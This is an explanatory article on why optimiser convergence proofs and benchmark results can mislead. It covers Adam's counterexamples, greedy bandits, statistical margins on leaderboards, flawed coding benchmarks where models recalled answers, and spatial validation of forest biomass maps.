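In Reddi and colleagues' simplest example, x must stay between −1 and 1, and every loss is a straight line. The slopes repeat in a cycle of C, −1, −1. With C = 3, the losses in one cycle add up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best choice is x = −1. The example meets every assumption of Kingma and Ba's theorem. They set β₁ to 0, which makes m equal to the current slope, and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here.

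Formulas in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) give the values at which v settles after a few cycles. These are 8.21 just after the slope of 3, then 1.72 and 1.07 after the next two slopes. Dividing each slope by the square root of its v gives scaled steps of 1.05, −0.76 and −0.97, which add up to −0.68. Adam subtracts its steps, so x rises by about 0.68 step sizes per cycle until it reaches +1, the worst point available. The loss there is 1 per cycle, compared with −1 at x = −1, so the average regret stays near 2/3 per step however long the run.

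The slope of 3 moves x in the right direction, but it also increases v, which shrinks the resulting step. By the time the slopes of −1 arrive, the 3 has little effect on v, so their steps are almost full size. Reddi and colleagues' replacement, *AMSGrad*, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. All three slopes then have the same divisor, and x drifts to −1.

The result depends heavily on the choice of β₂ = 0.1. With the common setting of 0.999, v hardly changes within a cycle, and Adam also moves in the right direction. The table gives the scaled steps in each case, with β₁ = 0.

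| Slope | Adam, β₂ = 0.1 | AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.1 | Adam, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| −1 | −0.76 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| −1 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| Sum over the cycle | −0.68 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Where x ends up | +1 (worst) | −1 (best) | −1 (best) |

Large slopes can break Adam at β₂ = 0.999 only if they come rarely enough for v to decay between them. Reddi and colleagues ran an experiment with a slope of 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, using β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Adam went to +1, which is the wrong answer, and AMSGrad went to −1. By the same arithmetic, Adam also moves the wrong way at β₂ = 0.999, though much more slowly. Their general proof uses a slope of C once every C steps and −1 otherwise, and it works for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂. Its conditions are far stricter than necessary, since at β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 they require C to be about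 42,600, when a value near 100 is enough.

Rare, large and informative gradients also occur outside such constructions. Reddi and colleagues began from reports that Adam and related methods sometimes failed to converge in practice, for instance on models that choose among a very large number of outputs.

### AMSGrad's proof also had a flaw

The proof for AMSGrad lets β₁ change over time, with a value β₁,t at each step that never exceeds the initial β₁. In the sum that limits the regret, the drop in squared distance to the best point at each step is multiplied by 1/(1 − β₁,t). Reddi and colleagues replaced all these factors with the largest one, 1/(1 − β₁), which gives a valid upper limit only if every drop is positive. Tran and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, showed that some are negative. They worked through two steps of AMSGrad by hand, using the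 slopes of 1,010 and −10 from the original experiment, and found that the squared distance fell by about 0.0126 and then rose by about 0.0009. They found the same mistake in Kingma and Ba's proof and in three other papers.

Tran and Phong proved a new regret bound for two common ways of shrinking β₁, and proposed a slightly modified algorithm, AdamX, for other schedules. Their paper appeared on 7 April 2019, and Reddi and colleagues revised their proof twelve days later. The corrected bound includes a factor of 2/(1 − β₁) that the original left out, which is 20 at β₁ = 0.9. It still grows no faster than √T, so AMSGrad's average regret goes to zero. The original proofs for Adam and AMSGrad both contained errors, but Adam's theorem was false while AMSGrad's was correct apart from a constant, so an error in a proof is not enough to show that the theorem is false.

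### For every setting there is a bad problem

Reddi and colleagues' general result did not cover settings with β₁ ≥ √β₂. In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty proved that Adam drifts to the wrong end for every choice of β₁ and β₂ when the slopes cycle through 2 + δ, −1, −1. Here δ is a small positive number that depends on the settings. They also proved this when the same slopes come in random order.

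They also extend the result to several of Adam's relatives, including AdamW and Muon. AdamW, which developers used to train the language models Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Muon, a newer method, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once. With a single parameter, Muon uses only the sign of m, so two small slopes together have more effect than one large one. But Muon is usually applied to large matrices, and an example with one active parameter is weak evidence of how it behaves there.

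The size of the failure matters as much as its existence. Average regret in Heilman and Mohanty's example settles at 2δ/3. At β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, δ can be at most about 0.00005, so Adam ends at the wrong point but loses less than 0.00004 per step. At β₂ = 0.95, which developers used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, the largest δ is about 0.003, which gives a loss of about 0.002 per step. At β₂ = 0.1, the loss is 2/3 per step. The theorem establishes that no fixed setting is safe on every problem, but this particular problem does little harm at the usual settings.

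In the counterexamples, β₁ and β₂ are fixed first and the problem is then chosen to make Adam fail, whereas a developer starts with a problem and then tunes the settings. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) analyses the developer's case and proves that, on a fixed problem, Adam can converge for any β₁ below √β₂ once β₂ is large enough, but may diverge when β₂ is small. This is consistent with the counterexamples, because every setting can fail on some problem while every problem still has a setting that works.

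An extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), adds that the range of dangerous settings widens as the data are divided into more batches. Even in the safe range, according to *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), Adam reaches only the neighbourhood of a critical point, where the gradient is zero. For a neural network, that may be far from the best solution.

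The proofs in this line of work also need checking. Heilman and Mohanty point out that the extended version's proof of divergence seems to require β₁ < √(1 − β₂). With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ would have to be under 0.19, far lower than the values used in practice. They suggest another example that should restore the result.

### What people train with

In their own tests, which they called preliminary, Reddi and colleagues found that AMSGrad beat Adam on a simple classifier of handwritten digits and on a small image network. But Heilman and Mohanty judge that Adam is still more widely used, and Kingma and Ba's paper on Adam has nearly 250,000 citations.

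One plausible reason is that AMSGrad's divisor never shrinks, which protects it from the three slopes but is a disadvantage after an unusually large gradient. Suppose that a parameter's gradients are about 1 in size and a single faulty batch produces one of 1,000. With β₂ = 0.999, v jumps to about 1,000. AMSGrad then divides that parameter's updates by about 32 for the rest of training, whereas Adam's divisor returns to within a factor of 1.5 of its old value after about 7,000 steps.

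Comparisons between training algorithms are hard to trust when each team tunes its own method more carefully than its rivals'. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is designed to prevent this. It fixes the hardware, the models and the data, and measures how long each algorithm takes to reach a target score on several tasks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 submissions. Entrants could compete with a limited amount of tuning for each task or with none.

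Distributed Shampoo won among the entries with tuning. It uses relations between parameters instead of scaling each one separately, and it trained about 28 percent faster than the baseline, a well-tuned relative of AdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of AdamW that needs no plan for shrinking the step size, won among the entries without tuning. It was about 8 percent faster than its baseline and was the only entry in that group to beat it.

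*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round that compared 13 submissions on nine tasks, with each submission using one configuration throughout. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, though it reached the target on only six tasks. An entry named AdEMAMix, after a method that blends a fast and a slow average of past gradients, came second. Its slow average was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks ran for only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the entry was effectively AdamW. The version that really used the slow average came twelfth.

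Muon came sixth. An algorithm gets no credit for a task if it misses the target, even narrowly, and Muon had several near misses. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12 percent easier, Muon rose to first place. The results also depended on tuning. They tried 100 configurations of each of four methods and scored them by the time allowed divided by the time needed. With the best configuration for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, scored 1.51. With one configuration for all tasks, NAdamW scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93. These results give a reason to try Muon when there is time to tune for a single task, but the AdamW family may be a better default.

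The convergence theorems don't help in choosing between AdamW and Muon, because Heilman and Mohanty's result covers both. AlgoPerf's results don't show how much speed one would lose by choosing AMSGrad for its guarantee, because none of the 13 submissions in 2026 was AMSGrad.

### Greedy learning in contextual bandits

In a *contextual bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly sees a situation, chooses an action and finds out only how that action turned out. A website that recommends films, for example, learns whether a visitor clicked on the film it showed but not whether they would have clicked on another. Most research on these problems concerns *exploration*, which means sometimes choosing an action that looks worse to learn more about it.

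A *greedy* learner always takes the action with the best predicted result and never explores deliberately. In the worst case it does badly. Suppose action A succeeds 50 percent of the time and action B 70 percent, and the learner tries each once. There is a 15 percent chance that A succeeds and B fails. The learner then rates B at zero and A above zero, and never tries B again. From then on it gets 0.2 fewer successes per round, on average, than it would with B, so its average regret never goes to zero.

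In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) compared greedy with several exploring methods on more than 500 datasets. They took ordinary classification data, treated the possible labels as actions, and told the learner only whether its chosen label was right. The best method overall was RegCB, which estimates a range of plausible losses for each action and picks the action whose range extends lowest. Greedy was a close second. On 330 datasets not used to choose the settings, RegCB had only 7 more significant wins than losses against greedy. Greedy had 54 more wins than losses against *ε-greedy*, which picks a random action in a fixed share of rounds.

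Greedy's second place depended on how answers were recorded and how settings were chosen, however. Those figures come from recording a right answer as −1 and a wrong one as 0. When Bietti and colleagues recorded a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1 instead, RegCB's lead over greedy grew from 7 to 64. They also compared the methods using each one's best settings for each dataset. In that comparison, with the −1 and 0 recording, greedy fell 93 behind Cover-NU, a method that spreads its choices over several good policies. Cover-NU itself departs from theory, because Bietti and colleagues removed the original method's random exploration of all actions, which they found made it inefficient.

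Greedy may do so well because the situations it faces vary. If visitors to the film website differ enough, the best guess is a comedy for one and a thriller for another, so the learner gathers data on both without deliberate exploration. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, by Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), ties greedy's success to this kind of variety. On four healthcare datasets, greedy was best or joint best on three and got stuck on a poor policy on the fourth. The paper's own method, Greedy-First, starts greedy and switches to exploration if the data suggest that greedy is not converging. It came first on the dataset where greedy got stuck. On another it did worse than greedy, though it would eventually have overtaken greedy in a longer run.

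### Why worst-case and typical performance differ

A worst-case guarantee limits a method's loss on even the hardest problem that satisfies the assumptions, while a benchmark measures performance on the problems somebody collected. A method with a better guarantee can do worse on a benchmark, because protecting against the hardest problem usually increases the loss on all the others. For example, an ε-greedy learner that picks at random among ten actions in a tenth of its rounds passes over the action it rates best in 9 percent of rounds, even when that action is always right. On an easy problem, those rounds account for nearly all of its loss. Bietti and colleagues found that the greedy method could be the best choice on datasets where ordinary supervised learning makes few errors, and that methods designed to withstand any data were weakest on those datasets.

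But the typical case depends on which datasets are in the collection. Of the 525 main datasets in the bandit comparison, 404 had only two actions, which leaves little to explore. Bietti and colleagues also shuffled the data, so the best action never changed over time. They name the lack of changing data as a key limitation. In a real recommendation system, tastes shift and new films appear, and a learner that stopped trying an action last year may never return to it, even if it has become the best one.

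A theorist can fairly reply that the proofs were useful in both cases. The analysis of Adam identified which gradients can cause it to fail, explained why a large β₂ is good advice, and led to AMSGrad and several other new algorithms. Someone whose training data includes rare but important examples now knows to raise β₂ or to try AMSGrad alongside Adam. RegCB, the overall winner of the bandit comparison, also came from theoretical work. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect than those of the cautious methods, because it assumes that the learner's model can represent the true losses, but this assumption lets it explore less. Greedy-First likewise uses a known weakness of the greedy method as the basis for a test that the learner can run on its own data.

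Exploration also has a benefit that regret doesn't measure. A record of partly random choices lets a team estimate how a different policy would have performed. ε-greedy produced far better records for this than greedy, RegCB or Cover-NU. A greedy learner's record contains almost nothing about the actions it avoided. A team that expects to compare new policies later may therefore accept some extra loss now.

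## Reading a benchmark leaderboard

A *leaderboard* ranks methods by their score on a benchmark. The ranking can depend on small choices in the rules, as Muon's jump to first place in AlgoPerf showed. Anyone choosing a top-ranked method needs to know which changes would reorder the ranking. The easiest first check is whether chance could explain the differences in score, since this takes little more than the scores and the number of test items.

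### A lead of 0.6 points

Suppose model A answers 80.0 percent of 10,000 test items correctly and model B answers 80.6 percent. If the items are random draws from a larger population, each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 10,000 items, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.56 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for B's lead would then run from −0.5 to 1.7 points, so A could still be the better model.

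Most leaderboards test every model on the same items, which allows a more precise comparison. When two models are compared, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. If, out of n items, B alone is right on b and A alone on c, B's lead is (b − c)/n, here 60 items out of 10,000, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n.

| Items on which the models differ | Only B right | Only A right | Standard error, in points | 95% interval for B's lead, in points |
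|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 230 | 170 | 0.20 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 1,030 | 970 | 0.45 | −0.3 to 1.5 |
| 3,164 (unrelated mistakes) | 1,612 | 1,552 | 0.56 | −0.5 to 1.7 |

B's lead is larger than chance would explain if the models differ on fewer than about 940 items. The two scores don't show how many items the models differ on, so a leaderboard is more useful if it publishes every answer, not only totals. Without the answers, a reader has to use the wide interval in the last row, which is usually too cautious because models tend to fail on the same items.

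Small gaps at the top of a leaderboard are common. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reproduces the 1999 leaderboard for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The best entry had an error rate of 0.7 percent and the next two had 0.8 percent, a difference of about ten misclassified digits. If the methods failed on mostly different digits, chance could easily produce a gap of ten.

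The winner of a crowded leaderboard has also probably scored a little above its true accuracy by luck. If 20 equally good models with a true accuracy of 80 percent made unrelated mistakes, the best of them would score about 80.7 percent on average. If the models shared mistakes, their scores would be closer together and this effect would be smaller. These figures don't include the variation from training the same method again.

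### Test sets that everyone reuses

The arithmetic above assumes that nobody used the test items to build the models. Researchers routinely break this assumption on popular benchmarks. They read each other's scores, keep the changes that raised them, tune further and test again. After some years, methods might lead the ranking because they fit quirks of those particular items, a problem statisticians call *adaptive overfitting*.

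Trying many models widens the margin only slowly if someone draws up the list beforehand. On 10,000 items, the formula given earlier for K possible models gives a margin of 1.2 points for one model, 2.2 for a thousand and 2.9 for a million. The formula does not apply when each model depends on the scores of the ones before it.

Organisers can guard against methods tuned to the leaderboard by choosing the winner on data held in reserve. Netflix, which offered a million dollars in 2006 for better predictions of film ratings, kept about three million ratings secret. Barocas and colleagues describe how it used half of them for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. Teams got no feedback on the second half, so they could not tune their methods to it.

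ImageNet and the smaller image collection CIFAR-10 had no such reserve, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for both. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check the labels under nearly the original instructions. They then tested a decade of published models on the 10,000 new images.

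Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The order hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent and stayed in 64th place. The old leader fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent and slipped to third, behind a close rival that had been fourth. On ImageNet a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

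By this formula, models A and B would score about 68.6 and 69.3 percent on the new images. Both would lose more than 11 points, and B would keep its lead.

Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the drop. Chance is too small to explain it, since it moves a score on 10,000 images by about one point at most. Adaptive overfitting should have lowered the scores of later models most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the old test set. But the slope of 1.11 means that for each point models gained on the old images, they gained slightly more on the new ones. That leaves a real difference between the old and new images as the remaining explanation.

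They tested this third explanation by varying how they selected images, using the share of workers who had picked each image as an example of its class. With the images that workers picked most often, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set. When they matched the original pick rates as well as they could, it was 12 points lower. All the images came from the same pool and had correct labels, yet the selection changed scores by about as much as the whole range among convolutional networks after AlexNet. A score such as "83 percent on ImageNet" therefore depends partly on how people selected the test images.

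The experiment can't rule out a form of overfitting that makes every model lose the same number of points, though that wouldn't change their order. It also doesn't explain why years of reuse did so little harm. Perhaps researchers react only to clear improvements, which limits how much the test set can mislead them. Or perhaps the models people try are too alike to overfit in very different ways. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favor one explanation over the other.

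Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although scores do not, even when the datasets are similar. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He grants most of the complaints about benchmarks, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world, but thinks critics have focused on scores when they should have looked at rankings. His best example is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web material and made as unlike ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

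If Hardt is right, a leaderboard can help someone choose between methods but can't predict how well a method will score in their own application. He does not extend the defence to today's language models. Developers train them on much of the internet, so outsiders don't know which models have seen material close to the test, and a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on more of that material. Hardt suggests correcting for this by briefly training every model on the same task data before the test.

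Language-model leaderboards also combine many tasks into one ranking, and the leaders can swap places when other models enter, even if neither leader has changed. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's places on three tasks and ranks the lowest total first. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, for a total of 4. Model B comes second on the first two and first on the third, for a total of 5. Then two weaker models enter, which lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third. A's total rises to 6 and B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead.

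### From ImageNet to camera traps and protein images

A ranking that holds on a new set of Flickr photographs may not hold on pictures from a clinic or a forest. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They took 19 network designs already trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the ConvNeXt networks of 2022 and including three Vision Transformers, with ImageNet accuracies from about 57 to 83 percent. They trained each network further on each of six image collections, tuning every combination extensively. Specialists had gathered the images for practical purposes, such as counting wild animals or screening for eye disease.

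Across all 19 designs, those with higher ImageNet scores tended to score higher on the practical task, but most of that trend came from the weakest networks. The table covers only designs that score above 70 percent on ImageNet, the ones anybody would now consider. The slope is the number of points gained on the practical task for each point gained on ImageNet, with every measure on a 0-to-100 scale.

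| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal in an automatic photograph | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose a crop disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
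| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Networks that scored ten points higher on ImageNet, roughly the gap between an ordinary and an excellent network of that period, scored about three points higher on the protein images, one point higher on the camera traps, and at most half a point higher on the other four datasets.

A flat line could also mean the task has no room for improvement. Fang and colleagues chose four of the datasets from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions, because thousands of competitors had already shown what score was possible. On the eye images, the winning entry reached 0.936 on the competition's measure of agreement with doctors. Fang and colleagues then trained three of their networks with larger images, more varied training pictures and extra data. Each network's score rose by at least 0.03, so the task still had room for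 improvement. But ResNet-152, which has a better ImageNet score than the smaller ResNet-50, reached 0.890 against ResNet-50's 0.896.

This argument is strong for the eye images but weak for the satellite ones. Every design above 60 percent on ImageNet scored over 98.5 percent on EuroSAT, so the EuroSAT scores probably stayed flat because they had little room to rise. Competition winners also used extra data and combined several networks, so their results prove that better scores were possible but not that any single design could have reached them. The eye test had only 732 images, too few to reliably detect a gap of about one point.

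Kornblith and others had found that ImageNet accuracy predicted success well on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 came from the web, often through the same search engines as ImageNet. They ruled out some simpler explanations for the difference between these and the practical datasets. The practical datasets have few classes, but so does CIFAR-10, where their set-up reproduced the strong relationship. Training sets were of similar size in both studies, and the number of parameters in a network did not predict its success either. The practical datasets were further from ImageNet than the 12 were, on a statistical measure of distance between image collections. Fang and colleagues conjecture that a large enough model trained on the web learns whatever a web-scraped test contains, but that this is not assured for pictures from a microscope.

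That narrows Hardt's claim. ImageNot is also web data, so results on it can't show that rankings hold for hospital data. Fang and colleagues found that, on five of the six practical datasets, they could predict a network's score better by combining its ImageNet accuracy with its average score on the other practical datasets than by using ImageNet accuracy alone. For someone with a new practical task, a leaderboard built from several such datasets is probably a better guide than one built from web photographs.

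The slopes date from 2022, and newer training has changed some of the results. Fang and colleagues also tested CLIP, a 2021 family of models trained on a much larger and more varied collection of web images. Its large version beat all 19 designs on four of the six tasks, and a version that accepts bigger pictures beat them on all six. With the design held fixed, the extra training data helped on the camera traps, protein images and cassava leaves, but its effect on the other tasks was less clear. DINOv3's good results on satellite tasks also suggest that broad web training now carries over to more kinds of images than ImageNet training did. Neither result shows that today's leading models would rank in the same order on a clinic's images as on a web benchmark, and a reader should not apply the 2022 slopes to those models.

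### One right answer or sixteen

Most leaderboards report the share of items that a model gets right on one try. Someone who will run the model thousands of times on similar cases may care more about whether it gets them right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures both for 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The benchmark has 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, which test the same skill with different wording, names or layouts. Each model answered every question six times. A family's strict score is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six for each of its questions are all correct. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, the probability for that question is one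 third, so a single wrong answer cuts the family's score by two thirds.

| Model | One try | All 16 answers right | 95% margin on the strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | ±4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | ±5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | ±5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | ±5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | ±6.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% | ±6.4 |
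| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | ±7.6 |

The five best models average 86 percent on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one try and by 29 when all sixteen tries must be right. The gap widens partly because small error rates compound over repeated tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, it would get all sixteen right only 70 percent of the time. It does much better because most of its failures are on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Users can find and avoid such failures more easily than occasional ones. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall comes from questions a model never gets right and half from answers that vary between tries.

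Small differences in the strict ranking mean little. Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes GPT-6.1 Sol when consistency counts, but with only 136 families, the margins of error are more than four times the gap between them. Scoring rules also affect the results. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent.

The figures also don't show how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because every question got into the benchmark after at least one of a handful of earlier models had failed it. Volunteers working alone without tools got 90.8 percent of the first questions in each family right, less than the leading models on one try. No one asked the volunteers to answer sixteen times, so the strict score has no human equivalent. The figures are still useful for comparing models and seeing where they make mistakes. Visual perception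 accounts for 73 percent of wrong answers. More reasoning before answering raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones.

### Memorised fixes and broken tests

A score is also meaningful only if the model had not seen the answers and the grading was correct. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability for two years, did not meet either condition. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug that volunteers reported and fixed in an open-source Python project. The model receives the bug report and the code, and passes if its fix satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI made this version of the benchmark in 2024 and had three engineers check each candidate problem.

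OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In one, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In others, the tests cover extra bugs that the description omits. The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that models found hard, but the 82 flawed problems still make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, no model could honestly score above about 84 percent, and the best models had reached 80.9 percent.

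Some models passed tasks that should have been close to impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. For one, its written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had added a parameter, which the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so from a task's ID number alone.

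A test that no model can pass lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. A test that a model can pass only by remembering the answer favours whichever model was trained on more of the material, and a few such tests can decide the order when the top scores are close.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents with human supervision judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and that engineers judged 249 broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space and the hidden test requires two. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent. The top score on the benchmark had risen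 from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3 percent must include passes on some of them. Some of those passes come from tests that accept incomplete repairs, and others may come from lucky guesses or memorization.

### The complaint about graph learning

In some fields, researchers object to the benchmarks themselves. Graph learning deals with data made up of points and links, such as atoms joined by bonds or users who follow one another. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues warn in *Position* (2025) that the field will lose relevance because of its poor benchmarks. They argue that too many of these benchmarks consist of flat drawings of small molecules that few chemists need, and that some have links that are irrelevant to the answer.

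*Have Graph -- Will Lift?* (2026) tested whether graph networks benefit from a molecule's real bonds. On three molecule datasets, it compared three kinds of network trained on the real bonds with the same kinds trained on a fixed pattern of links unrelated to the molecule. In five of nine comparisons, the networks trained on the fixed pattern did as well or better. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each experiment had only three runs and some results varied by more than ten points between runs. On one dataset, two of the networks did clearly worse without the real bonds. The paper also cites work in which models improved when researchers removed or scrambled the links.

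Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also retrained an older network whose 2021 score papers had been citing. Its error fell by more than 20 percent, which closed most of its gap to newer designs. The new version was about six times larger, so the gain did not come from tuning alone, but the leaderboard score had still understated what the older method could do.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues give the main counterargument to their own view. Neighbouring work on three-dimensional structures has flourished, most obviously in protein design, and graph networks have helped to find antibiotics and forecast the weather. The researchers read these successes as support for their view, because the work addressed real problems and had meaningful tests. That is plausible, but it also means that poor benchmarks did not stop good work where somebody had a problem worth solving.

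Many of the same researchers have since built an alternative, *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025). It has 38 datasets from areas such as chip design, weather and social networks, with fixed rules for tuning and baselines that ignore the links. In one task, a model is trained on earlier posts from the social network Bluesky and tested on how well it predicts the attention users will get for later ones. On the dataset built from quoted posts, a network that ignored the links had an average error of 0.784, and the best graph network had 0.734. This suggests the links carry some information, but even the best model explained less than a fifth of the variation in attention.

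Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67 percent of the papers, at least one method's result was significantly worse than one already on record for that method elsewhere, although the automatic collection may have mixed some results that are not comparable. The share was lower for a benchmark suite whose organisers keep a public leaderboard. Small datasets with known flaws, including Texas and Cornell, are gaining popularity. They appeared in 42 percent of the 2025 conference papers that used any of five major benchmark groups. In 57 percent of the papers with results on Cornell, the best known result for a network that ignores the graph's links beat every graph method in the paper.

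## Building test data that match the intended use

A team that plans to use a method needs its own test data, whatever the method's place on a leaderboard. The team first describes the cases the method will be used on. It then identifies how those cases differ from the training data, such as in time, place, machine or person, and splits its existing data by that difference. A hospital that wants predictions for next year's patients should train on earlier years and test on the latest one. A company that wants to sell the same model to other hospitals should train on some hospitals and test on the rest.

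### Random, time-based, group and spatial splits

| Split | How it works | What the score estimates | Example of a suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance decides which cases go into the test set | Performance on more cases from the same people, places and period | Filling gaps in a map that has evenly spread measurements |
| Time-based | The model trains on cases up to a date and the test uses later ones | Performance on future cases | Predicting next year's hospital admissions |
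| Group | All cases from one person, machine or site stay on the same side | Performance on new people, machines or sites | Diagnosing patients the model has never seen |
| Spatial | Whole areas go into the test set, or the team deletes training points near each test point | Performance at a distance from existing measurements | Mapping crops in a district that nobody has surveyed |

For data structured in space or time, Rolnick and colleagues recommend splitting by block, cluster or buffer zone, because a random split can greatly overstate performance in regions or conditions that the model has not seen. In a made-up example, a team has satellite readings for 500 pixels, ten from each of 50 fields. Half of the fields grow maize and half grow wheat. The ten pixels in each field have almost identical readings, which differ from those of other fields but are unrelated to the crop. The model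 assigns each new pixel the crop of the training pixel with the most similar reading.

If the team tests on 100 random pixels, nearly every one has a neighbour from its own field among the 400 training pixels. The model copies the neighbour's crop and gets nearly 100 percent right. If the team holds out ten whole fields instead, the model copies the crop of some unrelated field and gets about 50 percent right, no better than chance. The first score is the right estimate for a team that only wants to label the remaining pixels of those 50 fields, and the second is the right estimate for a team that wants to map other fields.

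Stricter splits leave fewer independent test cases, which widens the margin of error. Ten pixels from one field are closer to one case than to ten. Testing a model on 100,000 patients from five hospitals provides only five trials of how well it works at a new hospital.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect on a real problem, mapping forest biomass, the above-ground mass of trees. Climate researchers use biomass maps to estimate how much carbon forests store. Two widely used maps had good validation scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, so Ploton and colleagues suspected that the validation was flawed.

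They checked this with an unusually large dataset from inventories of logging concessions in five countries, which covered 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. They averaged the plots into one-kilometre squares, removed unsuitable squares and kept about 28,000. Then they trained a random forest to predict each square's biomass from nine satellite measurements and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

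They scored it by *cross-validation*, which splits the data into folds and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. One version used ten random folds, and the other used 44 clusters of neighbouring squares, with squares in the same cluster at most 150 km apart. They chose that distance because squares up to about 120 km apart have similar biomass. The table gives R², here the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, which ranges from 0 for no correlation to 1 for perfect correlation.

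| Test | R² | Typical error, in tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average everywhere | none | 82.0 |

The model explains more than half of the variation in biomass in the random test, but in the spatial test its error is only about 5 percent smaller than that of predicting the same number for every square.

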